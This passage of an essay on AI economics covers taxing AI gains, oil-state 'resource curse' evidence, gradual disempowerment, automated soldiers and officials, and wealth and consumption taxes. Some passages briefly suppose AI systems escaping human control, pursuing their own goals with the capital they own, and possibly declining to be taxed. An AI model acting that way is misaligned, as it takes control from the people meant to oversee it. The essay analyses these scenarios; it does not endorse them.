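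At a price of 45,000 euros, almost the whole benefit would go to the provider, and the state would recover its revenue only if the translator found a job that paid nearly as much as her old one. At 5,000 euros, a much lower-paid job would be enough, and her country as a whole would be far better off.

Competition between providers could keep the price of AI low. So could open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A local company could run such a model on its own computers, employ local engineers and pay tax on its profit at home. It would still have to buy chips from abroad, and the chipmakers might keep a large profit. But the price of AI could rise later if only a few companies could afford to develop the best models, or if customers found it hard to switch.

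I think the price of AI will matter more to most importing countries than the outcome of international tax talks. A government can tax a foreign provider's profit only if other countries cooperate or it is willing to face their tariffs. When competition lowers the price, that profit becomes savings for local firms and customers, whom the government can tax under its own laws.

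## Would governments that no longer depend on workers still serve them?

A government could collect plenty of money from AI and still lose some of its reasons to spend it on ordinary people. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Rulers need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the armed forces and run the administration.
2. This need gives people bargaining power. They can strike, evade taxes, desert or refuse orders, and a ruler who keeps them healthy and educated gets more out of them.
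3. AI takes over the work, generates the tax revenue and eventually replaces soldiers and officials.
4. Rulers then invest less in people and pay less attention to what they want.

Suppose a government spends 60,000 euros on extra education for a student, who then earns 5,000 euros more a year for 40 years. At the EU's average tax rate on labour of 37 per cent, the government gets back 74,000 euros (ignoring interest), which is 14,000 more than it spent. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 1,000 euros a year, the government gets back 14,800 euros and loses 45,200. It might still pay for the education because parents vote or ministers care about children, but it would no longer have a financial motive.

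### Two versions of the argument

Drago and Laine (2025) named this problem in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries without them. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that live on income from AI to neglect people, much as the rulers of some oil states neglect schools because their money comes from oil rather than from skilled workers.

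They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Norway gets about 30 per cent from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent, whereas corporate income tax supplies about 12 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country. On the figures from Bastani and colleagues, taxes on capital now supply about 21 per cent of what EU governments collect from labour, capital and consumption together. If the labour share fell from 52 to 20 per cent, with tax rates and consumption's share of the economy unchanged, taxes on capital would supply about 40 per cent. But that money would come from landlords, shops and factories as well as AI companies, so a government could rely heavily on taxing capital without depending on a few firms.

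*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader process in which people could lose influence over the state, the economy and culture as AI replaces them. People influence the state explicitly, for example by voting, but also implicitly, because it can't function without them. The paper argues that the implicit influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a state without it. People could lose this influence without anyone planning it, because a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind rivals that automate. Each government therefore has a reason to automate, even if all of them would prefer not to.

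Drago and Laine mostly expect human owners and officials to keep control, at least for a while, and to neglect everyone else, but Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose control too. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Elections might continue but eventually decide very little.

They also disagree about remedies. Drago and Laine put their hopes in strong democratic institutions and in technology that keeps people economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They warn that redistribution could make it worse, since a state that hands out AI's wealth gains economic power over people who live on the payments.

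### Evidence from oil states

Both accounts use rentier states as their main real-world example. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in a 1970 essay on Iran. He observed that a government with large payments from abroad can grow without taxing its citizens and use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up his point as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American Revolution's slogan.

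Some theorists expect a government that doesn't depend on workers to buy loyalty with generous welfare, and others expect a small elite to keep the money. Both have happened in countries with large resource incomes. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person (slightly over $8,000 a year), and each had the same ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so, claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

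Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they fear for their survival. On this view, Omanis did well because their ruler had reason to fear a revolt, even though he didn't need their taxes. Whether AI would protect rulers from revolt may therefore matter more than whether it replaces people's taxes.

Researchers have studied oil's effect on democracy much more than its effect on welfare. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found that more oil was associated with less democracy, although the association varied considerably by region and by countries'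 institutions.

Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, so these comparisons could mislead. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that oil held back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they classed 45 as unaffected or helped and eight as possibly harmed.

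In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the same data and models but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Before then, they found no strong evidence of a curse. Afterwards, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. With the threshold at $500, the difference was fivefold. They also point out that Haber and Menaldo had no proper control group. Most of the 53 countries became more democratic, but countries without oil did so faster.

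Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and rulers got the money themselves. Lall (2016) provides some support. Most researchers had dropped countries and years with missing figures. When Lall used statistical estimates to fill the gaps, several studies that had reached different conclusions all showed that oil has hindered democracy only since the nationalisations.

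Oil seems to have harmed democracy once the state captured the profits, which is a problem for AI policy because every proposal for sharing AI's gains through the government requires the state to capture some of them. A study of five former Soviet countries that Ross reviews also found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. But these countries were mostly autocracies, whose rulers could spend the money without answering to voters.

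Some specialists still doubt that there is a general resource curse. Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that oil may have helped democracy take root elsewhere. They think the small Gulf states distort the statistics because the data include monarchies that survived as independent countries but not similar ones that disappeared. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that researchers are perhaps further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson's later survey, *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, finds no consensus on a general curse but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

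### What happens when a democracy finds oil

Most rich countries with AI industries are democracies, so evidence that oil keeps dictators in power has little bearing on them. The evidence on democracies is weaker and more reassuring. Ross describes some studies in which oil makes democracies more stable, others in which it has no effect, and a few in which it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones.

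In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared countries after their peak of oil discoveries with an estimate of how they would have developed without the oil. Democracy scores were on average 8 per cent lower than that estimate. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic when they found most of their oil, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence that oil harms democracy when they left earlier democratic institutions out of the analysis. This suggests that some of the apparent harm comes from the institutions countries had before they found oil.

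Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service and independent media long before it found oil, and it now puts the proceeds in a fund for the public. Guyana, a small South American country, made an enormous oil find more recently. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil hasn't fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts. But Guyana has had the money for only a few years, and high oil revenue may take much longer to change a country's politics.

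Elections can also survive but serve voters less well. Ross reviews seven studies of regions or towns within countries such as Brazil, India and the United States, and in all seven, windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, towns that received more money from the federal government attracted less educated candidates for mayor, and a 10 per cent rise in these transfers increased the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points. These studies are probably a better guide to the risk for today's democracies than the history of the Gulf monarchies is, and they suggest that government would get worse but elections would continue.

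### Does paying taxes give people a voice?

Rentier-state theory assumes that people demand more from a government that takes their money. Ross describes the best direct test, a field experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored public officials more, while those in a "windfall" group did not. Because Paler assigned the conditions, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between countries.

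Surveys in 15 African countries fit the same pattern. Where resource income rose, people thought the government enforced taxes less strictly, and they wanted democracy less. Other things may have changed in these places at the same time. Ross calls the cross-country support for the theory "somewhat fragile".

These studies show that taxpayers are more attentive, but not that governments respond to them. They also don't show whether people would lose interest in politics if they lived on a public dividend. Villagers in Blora may have seen a windfall as somebody else's money. But people who depended on a monthly payment for food and rent might watch the government more closely than taxpayers do, although they could do less to punish it.

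Kevin Morrison, whose work Ross also reviews, found that revenue from sources other than taxes made both autocracies and democracies more stable. Autocracies spent more of it on social programmes, while democracies used it to cut taxes on elites. If democracies treated AI revenue the same way, ordinary voters could lose out even if they kept their full voting rights.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue from history that states extended political rights and public education partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. This is a plausible account of how democracy arose, but it doesn't follow that a democracy would collapse once those needs disappeared, because the conditions that helped create it may not be necessary to sustain it. Nobody can test this yet, since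 every existing democracy still needs workers and soldiers.

### How AI income differs from oil income

Oil production needs few local workers and almost no local customers. A ruler can export oil from a fenced-off port while the rest of the country falls apart. AI companies, by contrast, depend on a much larger network of businesses, including chipmakers, power plants, builders and the thousands of firms that buy their services. These businesses want working courts and reliable infrastructure, and many of them want customers with money.

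Drago and Laine reply that the economy may not need ordinary customers. Companies could trade with each other and with governments, and rich owners could spend their wealth on projects such as colonising Mars. They could be right in the long run, but household spending would have to become a small part of the economy first.

Consumption taxes don't solve the problem if the money being spent comes from the state. If a government pays a resident 100 euros and she spends it all, a tax that adds 19.6 per cent to prices brings back about 16 euros. The government would be in the same position if it paid her 84 euros and she paid no tax. So it depends on her as a taxpayer only as far as she has income from other sources.

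Geography also limits the comparison with oil. Most governments couldn't live on AI profits because the leading AI companies are abroad. These governments would still depend on taxes from their citizens, and would become poor as that revenue shrank.

Citizens of existing democracies can also vote, and pensioners show how much voters can achieve without working. Retired people do little work and don't serve as soldiers, yet pensions and other cash benefits cost EU governments almost as much as public services do. The example has limits, since younger people support pensions partly because they expect to retire or don't want to support their parents themselves. If nearly everyone lived on public payments, however, the recipients would be an overwhelming majority of voters.

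The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil helped democracy in unequal Latin American countries, because a government with oil money had less need to take the property of the rich, who then had less reason to resist democracy. AI is less likely to help in this way, because the rich would own the AI that voters wanted to tax.

In other respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for whatever comes next. Oil also can't arrest protesters, as AI might, and the Shah of Iran fell in 1979 despite enormous oil revenue.

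### The influence of AI's owners

A government that stopped depending on workers for revenue would depend more on whoever paid the taxes instead. Suppose workers supply 40 per cent of a government's revenue. One in five of them would have to stop paying to cut total revenue by 8 per cent, which would take an enormous movement. If five AI companies supplied that 40 per cent in equal shares, any one of them could cause the same loss by moving abroad.

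Dorrell warns in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that a government that no longer depends on workers might respond to a narrower group of corporate interests. Companies can already lobby successfully without AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. AI would give companies larger profits and perhaps better tools of persuasion.

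In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme case in which a few companies supply most of the world's cognitive work and could withhold it from a country or from firms they disliked. The power to strike would pass from workers to the owners of machines. Elites who no longer needed an educated population might also try to reverse reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents these outcomes as tail risks, not forecasts. The companies would have this power only if competitors couldn't easily catch up, so he considers competition policy a critical defence. Cheap and widely available AI would reduce this danger considerably.

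Workers can still resist. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in writing scripts. Dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and later won protection against fully automated equipment. But both groups succeeded because their employers needed them. If that leverage is going to disappear, people have a reason to write their protections into law while they have it. *Position* makes this case for taxes on AI, and the same argument applies equally to voting rules, limits on surveillance and the ownership of assets.

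### Automated officials and soldiers

Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to two protections this gives citizens. Soldiers and police can turn on a government that mistreats the communities they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, such as firing on a crowd. Judges and officials have a less visible form of the same power because they decide how to apply the rules. Machines that always obeyed the government would provide none of these protections.

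Oil states offer only indirect evidence. Ross notes studies suggesting that oil-rich autocrats spend heavily on repression, or on keeping the military loyal in case of an uprising. This spending suggests that rulers can't take loyalty for granted. No government has yet replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines, so the claim that doing so would free rulers from public pressure is based on reasoning, not observation. The reasoning is strong, though, because it requires only that machines follow orders more reliably than people do.

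In civilian administration, the change could be slower and harder to see. The American government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses of AI across its departments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reports that most of them generated data, simplified it or supported human decisions. More capable systems could make the decisions themselves and leave people to supervise.

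Bullock and colleagues use a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software to illustrate how automation can reduce discretion in law enforcement. The software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police officers usually let it pass. Regulators could see every case when software did it, and they required the cars to stop fully. If governments enforced every law against people this strictly, many tolerable laws would become oppressive. But automated decisions can also be fairer than the ones they replace. The US tax authority's simple automated system audits many poor families because their returns are easy to check, and a more capable system could examine the complicated returns of rich people.

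*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) offers a little evidence on whether citizens can still see what an automated administration does. It finds that as countries put more government services online, the public record becomes less likely to contain any AI incident. This could mean digital administrations hide their failures, but it could also mean they fail less often. One of the paper's checks rests on only six countries, so the result is little more than a reason to investigate further.

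### A state too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues start from the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that people are free only where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A country can leave the corridor on either side, ending up with a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to enforce rules or protect rights.

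AI could push countries towards despotism by making people easier to watch. Governments used to need people to review surveillance recordings, so they could examine only a few. An AI system can examine them all at little cost and combine them with records of payments, messages and movements. Drago and Laine rely on this argument when they doubt that the threat of revolt, which seems to have protected people in Oman, would protect people from an AI-powered autocracy.

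AI could also overwhelm the state. People and companies could use it to build financial structures that no tax inspector understands, invent convincing false identities or hide their communications. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might do more than officials can follow. Organisations that coordinate thousands of agents could outperform government departments, and citizens might start to rely on them to provide services, keep them safe or settle disputes. A state this weak would have little power to exploit its people, but it would also be unable to tax AI companies or protect anyone from them.

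Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help society restrain the state in some ways. It could let governments consult millions of people on a proposal and take their answers seriously, and personal AI agents could help people deal with officials or understand a complicated law. They also recommend technical protections for privacy and human oversight of important decisions. No one knows whether these measures would be enough, since governments have little experience with any of them on a large scale.

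A government could be despotic and absent at the same time. It could watch its citizens closely and punish them for small offences, yet be unable to make a powerful AI company pay its taxes.

The design of the tax system affects whether a government still serves workers when it no longer depends on them. If it collects too little from AI, it may become too weak to serve anyone. If it collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies, it may put those companies' interests first. A tax base spread across many companies, landowners and consumers with incomes of their own would make it harder for any one group to dictate policy.

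## Which general taxes could reach the gains from AI?

A government can collect a share of AI's gains without a special tax. It can tax them when a company makes a profit, when the company's shares rise in value, while somebody owns the shares, or when the owner spends the money. These taxes differ in how much they discourage investment and how long the public waits for its share.

### From taxing work to taxing spending

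Korinek and Lockwood, who showed that taxes on work can raise little once labour's share of income is small, expect the main source of tax revenue to change twice. In the first stage, machines take over most work, but people still own the machines and consume most of what they produce. In the second, AI systems also use much of the output themselves, so relatively little of it is sold to consumers.

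| | Tax on labour | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
| First stage | Irrelevant | Main role | Supporting role |
| Second stage | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main role |

Consumption taxes do well in the first stage because people pay them whatever the source of their money. Suppose a tax adds 25 per cent to all prices. A worker who earns $100 and spends it gets $80 worth of goods, just as if the government had taken 20 per cent of her wage. A man with $1,000 in savings can buy $800 worth of goods, just as if the government had taken 20 per cent of his savings once. A constant consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a tax on labour plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at the rate

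equivalent rate = consumption tax rate ÷ (1 + consumption tax rate)

The two systems bring in money at different times, so the government has to save or borrow to make them match exactly. The consumption tax also reaches economic rents, such as income from land, when the people who receive them spend the money.

Unlike a tax on the normal return, it does not reduce the reward for saving. The table shows what the man with $1,000 can buy if his savings earn 5 per cent a year.

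| When he spends the money | No tax | 25% consumption tax | 40% tax on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| After 10 years | $1,629 | $1,303 | $1,344 |
| After 30 years | $4,322 | $3,458 | $2,427 |

The consumption tax takes a fifth of the saver's purchasing power whenever he spends. The tax on returns takes nothing if he spends at once and 44 per cent if he waits 30 years, so it encourages him to spend early. If many people do so, the economy has less capital and produces less. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government could abolish any tax on the normal return, raise the consumption tax instead and leave nobody worse off.

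Governments rarely propose a one-time tax on existing wealth openly, because owners would call it expropriation and fear that it would be repeated. An unexpected rise in consumption tax has a similar effect but attracts less of that criticism. It can still seem unfair, because a retired nurse who paid income tax on her wages for 40 years, for example, would pay tax again when she spent her savings.

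Korinek and Lockwood calculate the rate at which a single tax could raise all American tax revenue, about a quarter of GDP. The rate would be about 31 per cent for a flat tax on personal income, which is roughly 80 per cent of GDP, and 37.5 per cent for a flat tax on consumption, which is about two thirds of GDP. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the consumption tax is added to the price. If someone pays $137.50 for $100 worth of goods, about 27 per cent of her spending goes to tax. Even so, 37.5 per cent is almost twice what consumption taxes now add to prices in the EU, and the tax would have to cover rent, food and medical care, which many countries tax lightly or not at all.

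### How high could a consumption tax go?

Today, high taxes on wages or spending discourage people from working. If machines did all the work, this problem would disappear, and in the model the government could raise the consumption tax without limit. Suppose an economy has $2,000 to spend, of which one person owns $1,900 and another $100, and the government divides the revenue equally between them. With a 100 per cent consumption tax, they can buy goods worth $1,450 and $550. With a 900 per cent tax, they can buy goods worth $1,090 and $910.

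Long before that point, people would buy on the black market or produce more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a dishwasher. A tax applies to the machine but not to the time spent washing dishes by hand, so some people wash by hand even though the machine would do it better. The harm from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the harm. Governments could reduce it by taxing some goods more than others, such as those used in time-consuming hobbies, but this would complicate the tax system.

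If such problems limit how high the consumption tax can go, taxing the normal return to capital becomes worthwhile in the model, provided some people own much more capital than others. This is because, under the square rule, a very small tax on returns does almost no harm to saving but raises money from the rich that the government can share out. The best rate is the point beyond which a further increase would do more harm than good.

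Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that shifting to consumption taxes would be much of a shock. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the American income tax works rather like a progressive consumption tax for most households because they can deduct many kinds of saving. He also expects fairly low rates to be enough if AI brings abundance. If the economy doubled and public spending rose by only half, the American rate would fall from 37.5 to about 28 per cent, but it would stay at 37.5 per cent if voters wanted public services to grow as fast as the economy.

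### Should governments tax the normal return anyway?

The proof that nobody would lose from abolishing capital taxes depends on assumptions that AI could undermine. It requires each person's earning power to stay constant over time and everyone to be able to borrow freely. If a programmer lost her job to AI at 30, her earning power would fall, and her bank would probably limit how much she could borrow. If she had no savings, she would gain nothing directly from untaxed returns but would still pay the higher consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that households like hers could end up worse off. This weakens the case against capital taxes but doesn't establish how high they should be.

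Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, say a theoretical result should guide policy only if it rests on mechanisms that matter in practice and survives reasonable changes to the model. They conclude that the most famous proofs against taxing capital income are not relevant to policy and recommend taxing it. One practical reason is that a low rate on capital income encourages people to disguise their pay as profit. For example, the owner of a small software company can often choose whether to pay herself a salary or a dividend.

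Almost every country taxes dividends, capital gains and company profits despite the theory. Weinzierl suggests a political reason, which is that these taxes make the economic system seem legitimate. He expects this benefit to grow if the owners of AI become extremely rich. Korinek and Lockwood's model omits the benefit because it measures people's welfare only by their consumption and work. The model therefore treats an unspent fortune as harmless, although its owner can use it to influence elections and laws.

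Growiec and colleagues also favour taxing capital. They expect almost all income eventually to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. They argue that governments can reduce inequality only through policies aimed at this ownership or the income from it, such as a universal payment financed by capital taxes. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood about the first stage is smaller than it seems, because a consumption tax also takes a share of existing wealth. The disagreement matters most for owners who reinvest nearly everything, because they would pay little consumption tax.

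### Taxing only economic rent

Governments can avoid most of this dispute if they tax only economic rent and leave the normal return untaxed. One way is a cash-flow tax. A company deducts the full cost of an investment at once, gets a refund if the deduction exceeds its income, and later pays tax on everything the investment brings in. It can't deduct interest.

Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent and investors need a return of 8 per cent. Two data centres each cost $100 million and, for simplicity, pay out everything after one year. The first earns 8 per cent and the second 20 per cent.

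| | Earns 8% | Earns 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Refund when the company invests | $50m | $50m |
| Investors' own money | $50m | $50m |
| Tax when the project pays out | $54m | $60m |
| Investors' money after tax | $54m | $60m |
| Present value of the tax to the government | $0 | $5.6m |

The government acts like a silent partner that pays half the costs and takes half the proceeds. Investors in the first project still earn 8 per cent on their own money, so they build it. The government gains nothing from the first project but collects half the rent from the second. An ordinary 50 per cent tax on profit would cut the first project's return to 4 per cent, so nobody would build it.

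The United States already has half of such a tax, since companies can deduct the full cost of many investments immediately. But they can often deduct interest too, and together the two deductions can turn the tax into a subsidy. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 8 per cent to cover the full cost of a project that earns 7 per cent. At the American corporate rate of 21 per cent, the immediate deduction saves it $21 million in tax on its other profits. A year later, after deducting the interest, it pays $20.8 million in tax on the project and needs another $1 million to repay the loan. If it can earn 8 per cent on the $21 million over that year, it comes out about $0.9 million ahead on a project that loses money before tax.

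Telling rent from a reward for risk is harder. Suppose ten AI start-ups each spend $100 million, nine fail and the tenth returns $1,080 million. The investors have made 8 per cent overall, the least they would accept, but the winner's $980 million profit looks like rent. If a windfall tax took 50 per cent of that profit, they would get back only $590 million on the $1 billion they invested, and they wouldn't fund the next ten. A cash-flow tax at the same rate would preserve their 8 per cent return, because it would refund $500 million to the ten companies at the start and collect $540 million from the winner.

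The cash-flow tax therefore works only if the government pays its share of the losses. Many tax systems instead make companies carry losses forward and deduct them from future profits, which doesn't help a company that closes. Paying failed AI companies would also be unpopular and attract fraud.

Some rents are easier to identify, such as those Korinek and Lockwood mention from satellite orbital slots and deposits of the rare earths used in computer hardware. But a heavy tax on known deposits may discourage companies from looking for new ones. In the model, if officials can't separate rent from the normal return and consumption taxes are capped, a single tax on both is justified. The best rate is higher than it would be without any rent, because the part of the tax that falls on rent does no damage.

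### Reforms available now

Many simpler changes to American tax law are possible. Suppose a founder owns shares that cost her almost nothing and are now worth $2 billion. Her part of the company's yearly profit is $80 million before tax, on which the company pays $16.8 million at the full corporate rate. The company pays no dividends, and she never sells shares, borrowing against them instead to spend $20 million a year. Under present law she owes no tax on the $2 billion gain, and after her death her heirs owe no income tax on it either.

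| Reform | What it would collect |
|---|---|
| Raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 35% | $11.2m more a year, from the company |
| End the step-up in basis at death | $476m when her heirs sell |
| Tax unrealised gains at 25% | $500m |
| One-time wealth tax of 5% | $100m |
| VAT of 20% on spending above $30,000 a year | About $4m a year |

(The table leaves out the estate tax.)

Zachary Liscow, a legal scholar quoted in Dynan and colleagues' survey of options, wants to raise the corporate tax rate to its historical level, restore the pre-2017 top income tax rate and end the step-up. He argues that existing taxes already reach about 60 per cent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 per cent, and that his changes would not rely on untested constitutional theories or require complicated valuations of people's assets.

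A higher corporate tax rate would fall largely on rents, because deductions for equipment and interest already shield much of the normal return. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the combined corporate and capital gains tax rate on rents is 28 per cent. Restoring the 35 per cent corporate rate that applied until 2017 would raise the combined rate to about 41 per cent. Taxing shareholders' gains in full and without delay would have almost the same effect.

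The corporate tax falls on foreign shareholders, pension funds and charitable endowments, many of which owe no American tax on capital gains. But companies can reduce what they owe by moving profits abroad, which wouldn't reduce a tax on a resident shareholder's gains.

Ending the step-up would give people less reason to hold shares until they die, but it would bring in money slowly if heirs took over the founder's purchase price. If they kept the shares for another 30 years, the $476 million would be worth about $63 million today at an interest rate of 7 per cent. A government could collect the money sooner by treating death as a sale.

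Liscow's 60 per cent figure covers almost 200,000 American households, while the largest gains from AI have gone to a far smaller group. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) finds that the combined wealth of the 250 billionaires living in California grew by 144 per cent between 2023 and 2025, as AI lifted the share prices of technology companies. At least 80 per cent of that wealth consists of gains on which nobody has paid income tax. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, paid no California income tax on their holdings in its parent company in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay. Each man's share of the company's profits over those three years was about $10 billion.

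A tax on unrealised gains would reach this wealth before its owners sell. President Biden's administration proposed a minimum tax of 25 per cent on income plus unrealised gains for people worth more than $100 million. They could have spread the first payment over nine years and would not have paid again on the same gain when they sold.

The main difficulty is that values change quickly, and shares in private companies have no daily market price. Boll and colleagues note that investors valued the AI company Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. An early investor who owned 1 per cent would have gained almost $6 billion on paper. A 25 per cent tax on that gain would take nearly $1.5 billion, and if the valuation later collapsed, the government would have to decide whether to refund it.

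A progressive VAT would avoid these valuations. Dynan and colleagues describe one that excludes moderate amounts of consumption. With the 20 per cent rate and $30,000 exclusion in the table, a household that spent $40,000 would pay 5 per cent of its spending and one that spent $1 million would pay 19.4 per cent. Such a tax can also reach gains that people have already made but not yet spent. A VAT can finance public services if many people spend a lot, but it does little to reduce the largest fortunes. The founder would pay only 0.2 per cent of her wealth a year.

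### California's vote on a wealth tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on a tax very close to the one-time tax on existing wealth in Korinek and Lockwood's theory. Proposition 40 would have taken 5 per cent of the worldwide wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, payable over five years, with most of the money going to health care. To stop people from leaving to avoid it, the tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, about five weeks after the final text appeared.

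Estimates of how much the tax would raise differed widely. Boll and colleagues, one of whom advised on the proposal's design, expected about $100 billion. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, expected about $40 billion because many billionaires had already left. After subtracting the income tax that those who moved would no longer pay, they concluded that the state would lose about $25 billion overall. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Proposition 40*, forecast that the tax would raise tens of billions of dollars, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

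The Hoover result depends heavily on how long the losses last. Boll and colleagues object that the study treats a one-time tax as if it drove people away permanently. At the 1.5 per cent discount rate they say it used, the $65 billion difference between the study's two figures equals a loss of about $1 billion a year forever. At 3 per cent, the same losses would be worth about $33 billion today, and the state would come out ahead even if the tax raised only $40 billion.

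Boll and colleagues have a good argument if the tax happens only once, since nobody can escape it by moving afterwards. But a billionaire who expects another one has a reason to leave, and that expectation is reasonable because the union behind the measure has promised to try again in 2028. Korinek and Lockwood set aside one-time wealth taxes as impractical because of the same problem. Based on how billionaires have responded to state estate taxes, Boll and colleagues estimate that a state could lose about 21 per cent of the taxable wealth if it announced a 5 per cent tax well in advance.

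Voters rejected the proposal by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. Only another popular vote can undo the ban. The $378 million that opponents spent was less than 0.4 per cent of what supporters hoped the tax would raise, so even a small chance of changing the outcome made it a good investment. The spending may not have decided the vote, though, because Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed the tax.

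*A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) reports that taxes on high incomes did better with voters. Californians extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted a graduated income tax with a top rate of 8.4 per cent. These taxes will collect money from well-paid AI engineers and from investors who sell shares, but very little from a founder who never sells.

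### When AI systems keep most of what they produce

A tax on wealth becomes the main source of revenue in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. Their model assumes an extreme case in which AI systems own all the capital, spend part of their output on their own goals and reinvest the rest. People live entirely on what the government collects. Setting the tax is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. A higher tax gives people more today but slows the growth of capital, which leaves less for future generations.

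The best yearly tax rate in the model is

tax rate = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's, G is how much the capital would multiply in a year without the tax, and σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption for a higher return. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future. Korinek and Lockwood put this at about 4 per cent. Growth then makes no difference, because two effects cancel out. Fast growth makes it more rewarding to leave the capital alone, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the money less.

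When σ is below 1, as it is in most estimates, the second effect is stronger. If σ is 0.5 and capital would grow by 20 per cent a year before tax, the best tax rate is about 11 per cent. The next table shows what each tax rate would collect under the same growth assumption if AI capital started at $100 billion.

| Yearly tax rate | First year | 14 years later | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.8bn | $35bn | $335bn |
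| 10.6% | $12.7bn | $34bn | $106bn |
| 16.7% | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |

Because the tax applies to the whole stock of capital as well as the year's return, it takes a much larger share of the year's growth than its rate. In the first year, the 4 per cent rate takes $4.8 billion of the $20 billion in growth, or 24 per cent. The 10.6 per cent rate takes 63 per cent of the growth, and the 16.7 per cent rate takes all of it.

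In the model, AI systems pay the tax and never try to avoid it. Weinzierl asks why AI that had escaped human control would let people tax it, and suspects that taxation would mean little then. If people remained in charge, he sees less of a problem than Korinek and Lockwood do, because capital taxes are already common and losing some investment would hardly matter in a world of abundance.

The second stage could also arrive even if humans kept control of AI, if a few people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted to buy and reinvested the rest of their income. Ordinary courts and tax offices could then collect the tax, provided the owners' political influence didn't prevent it and they couldn't move their capital abroad.

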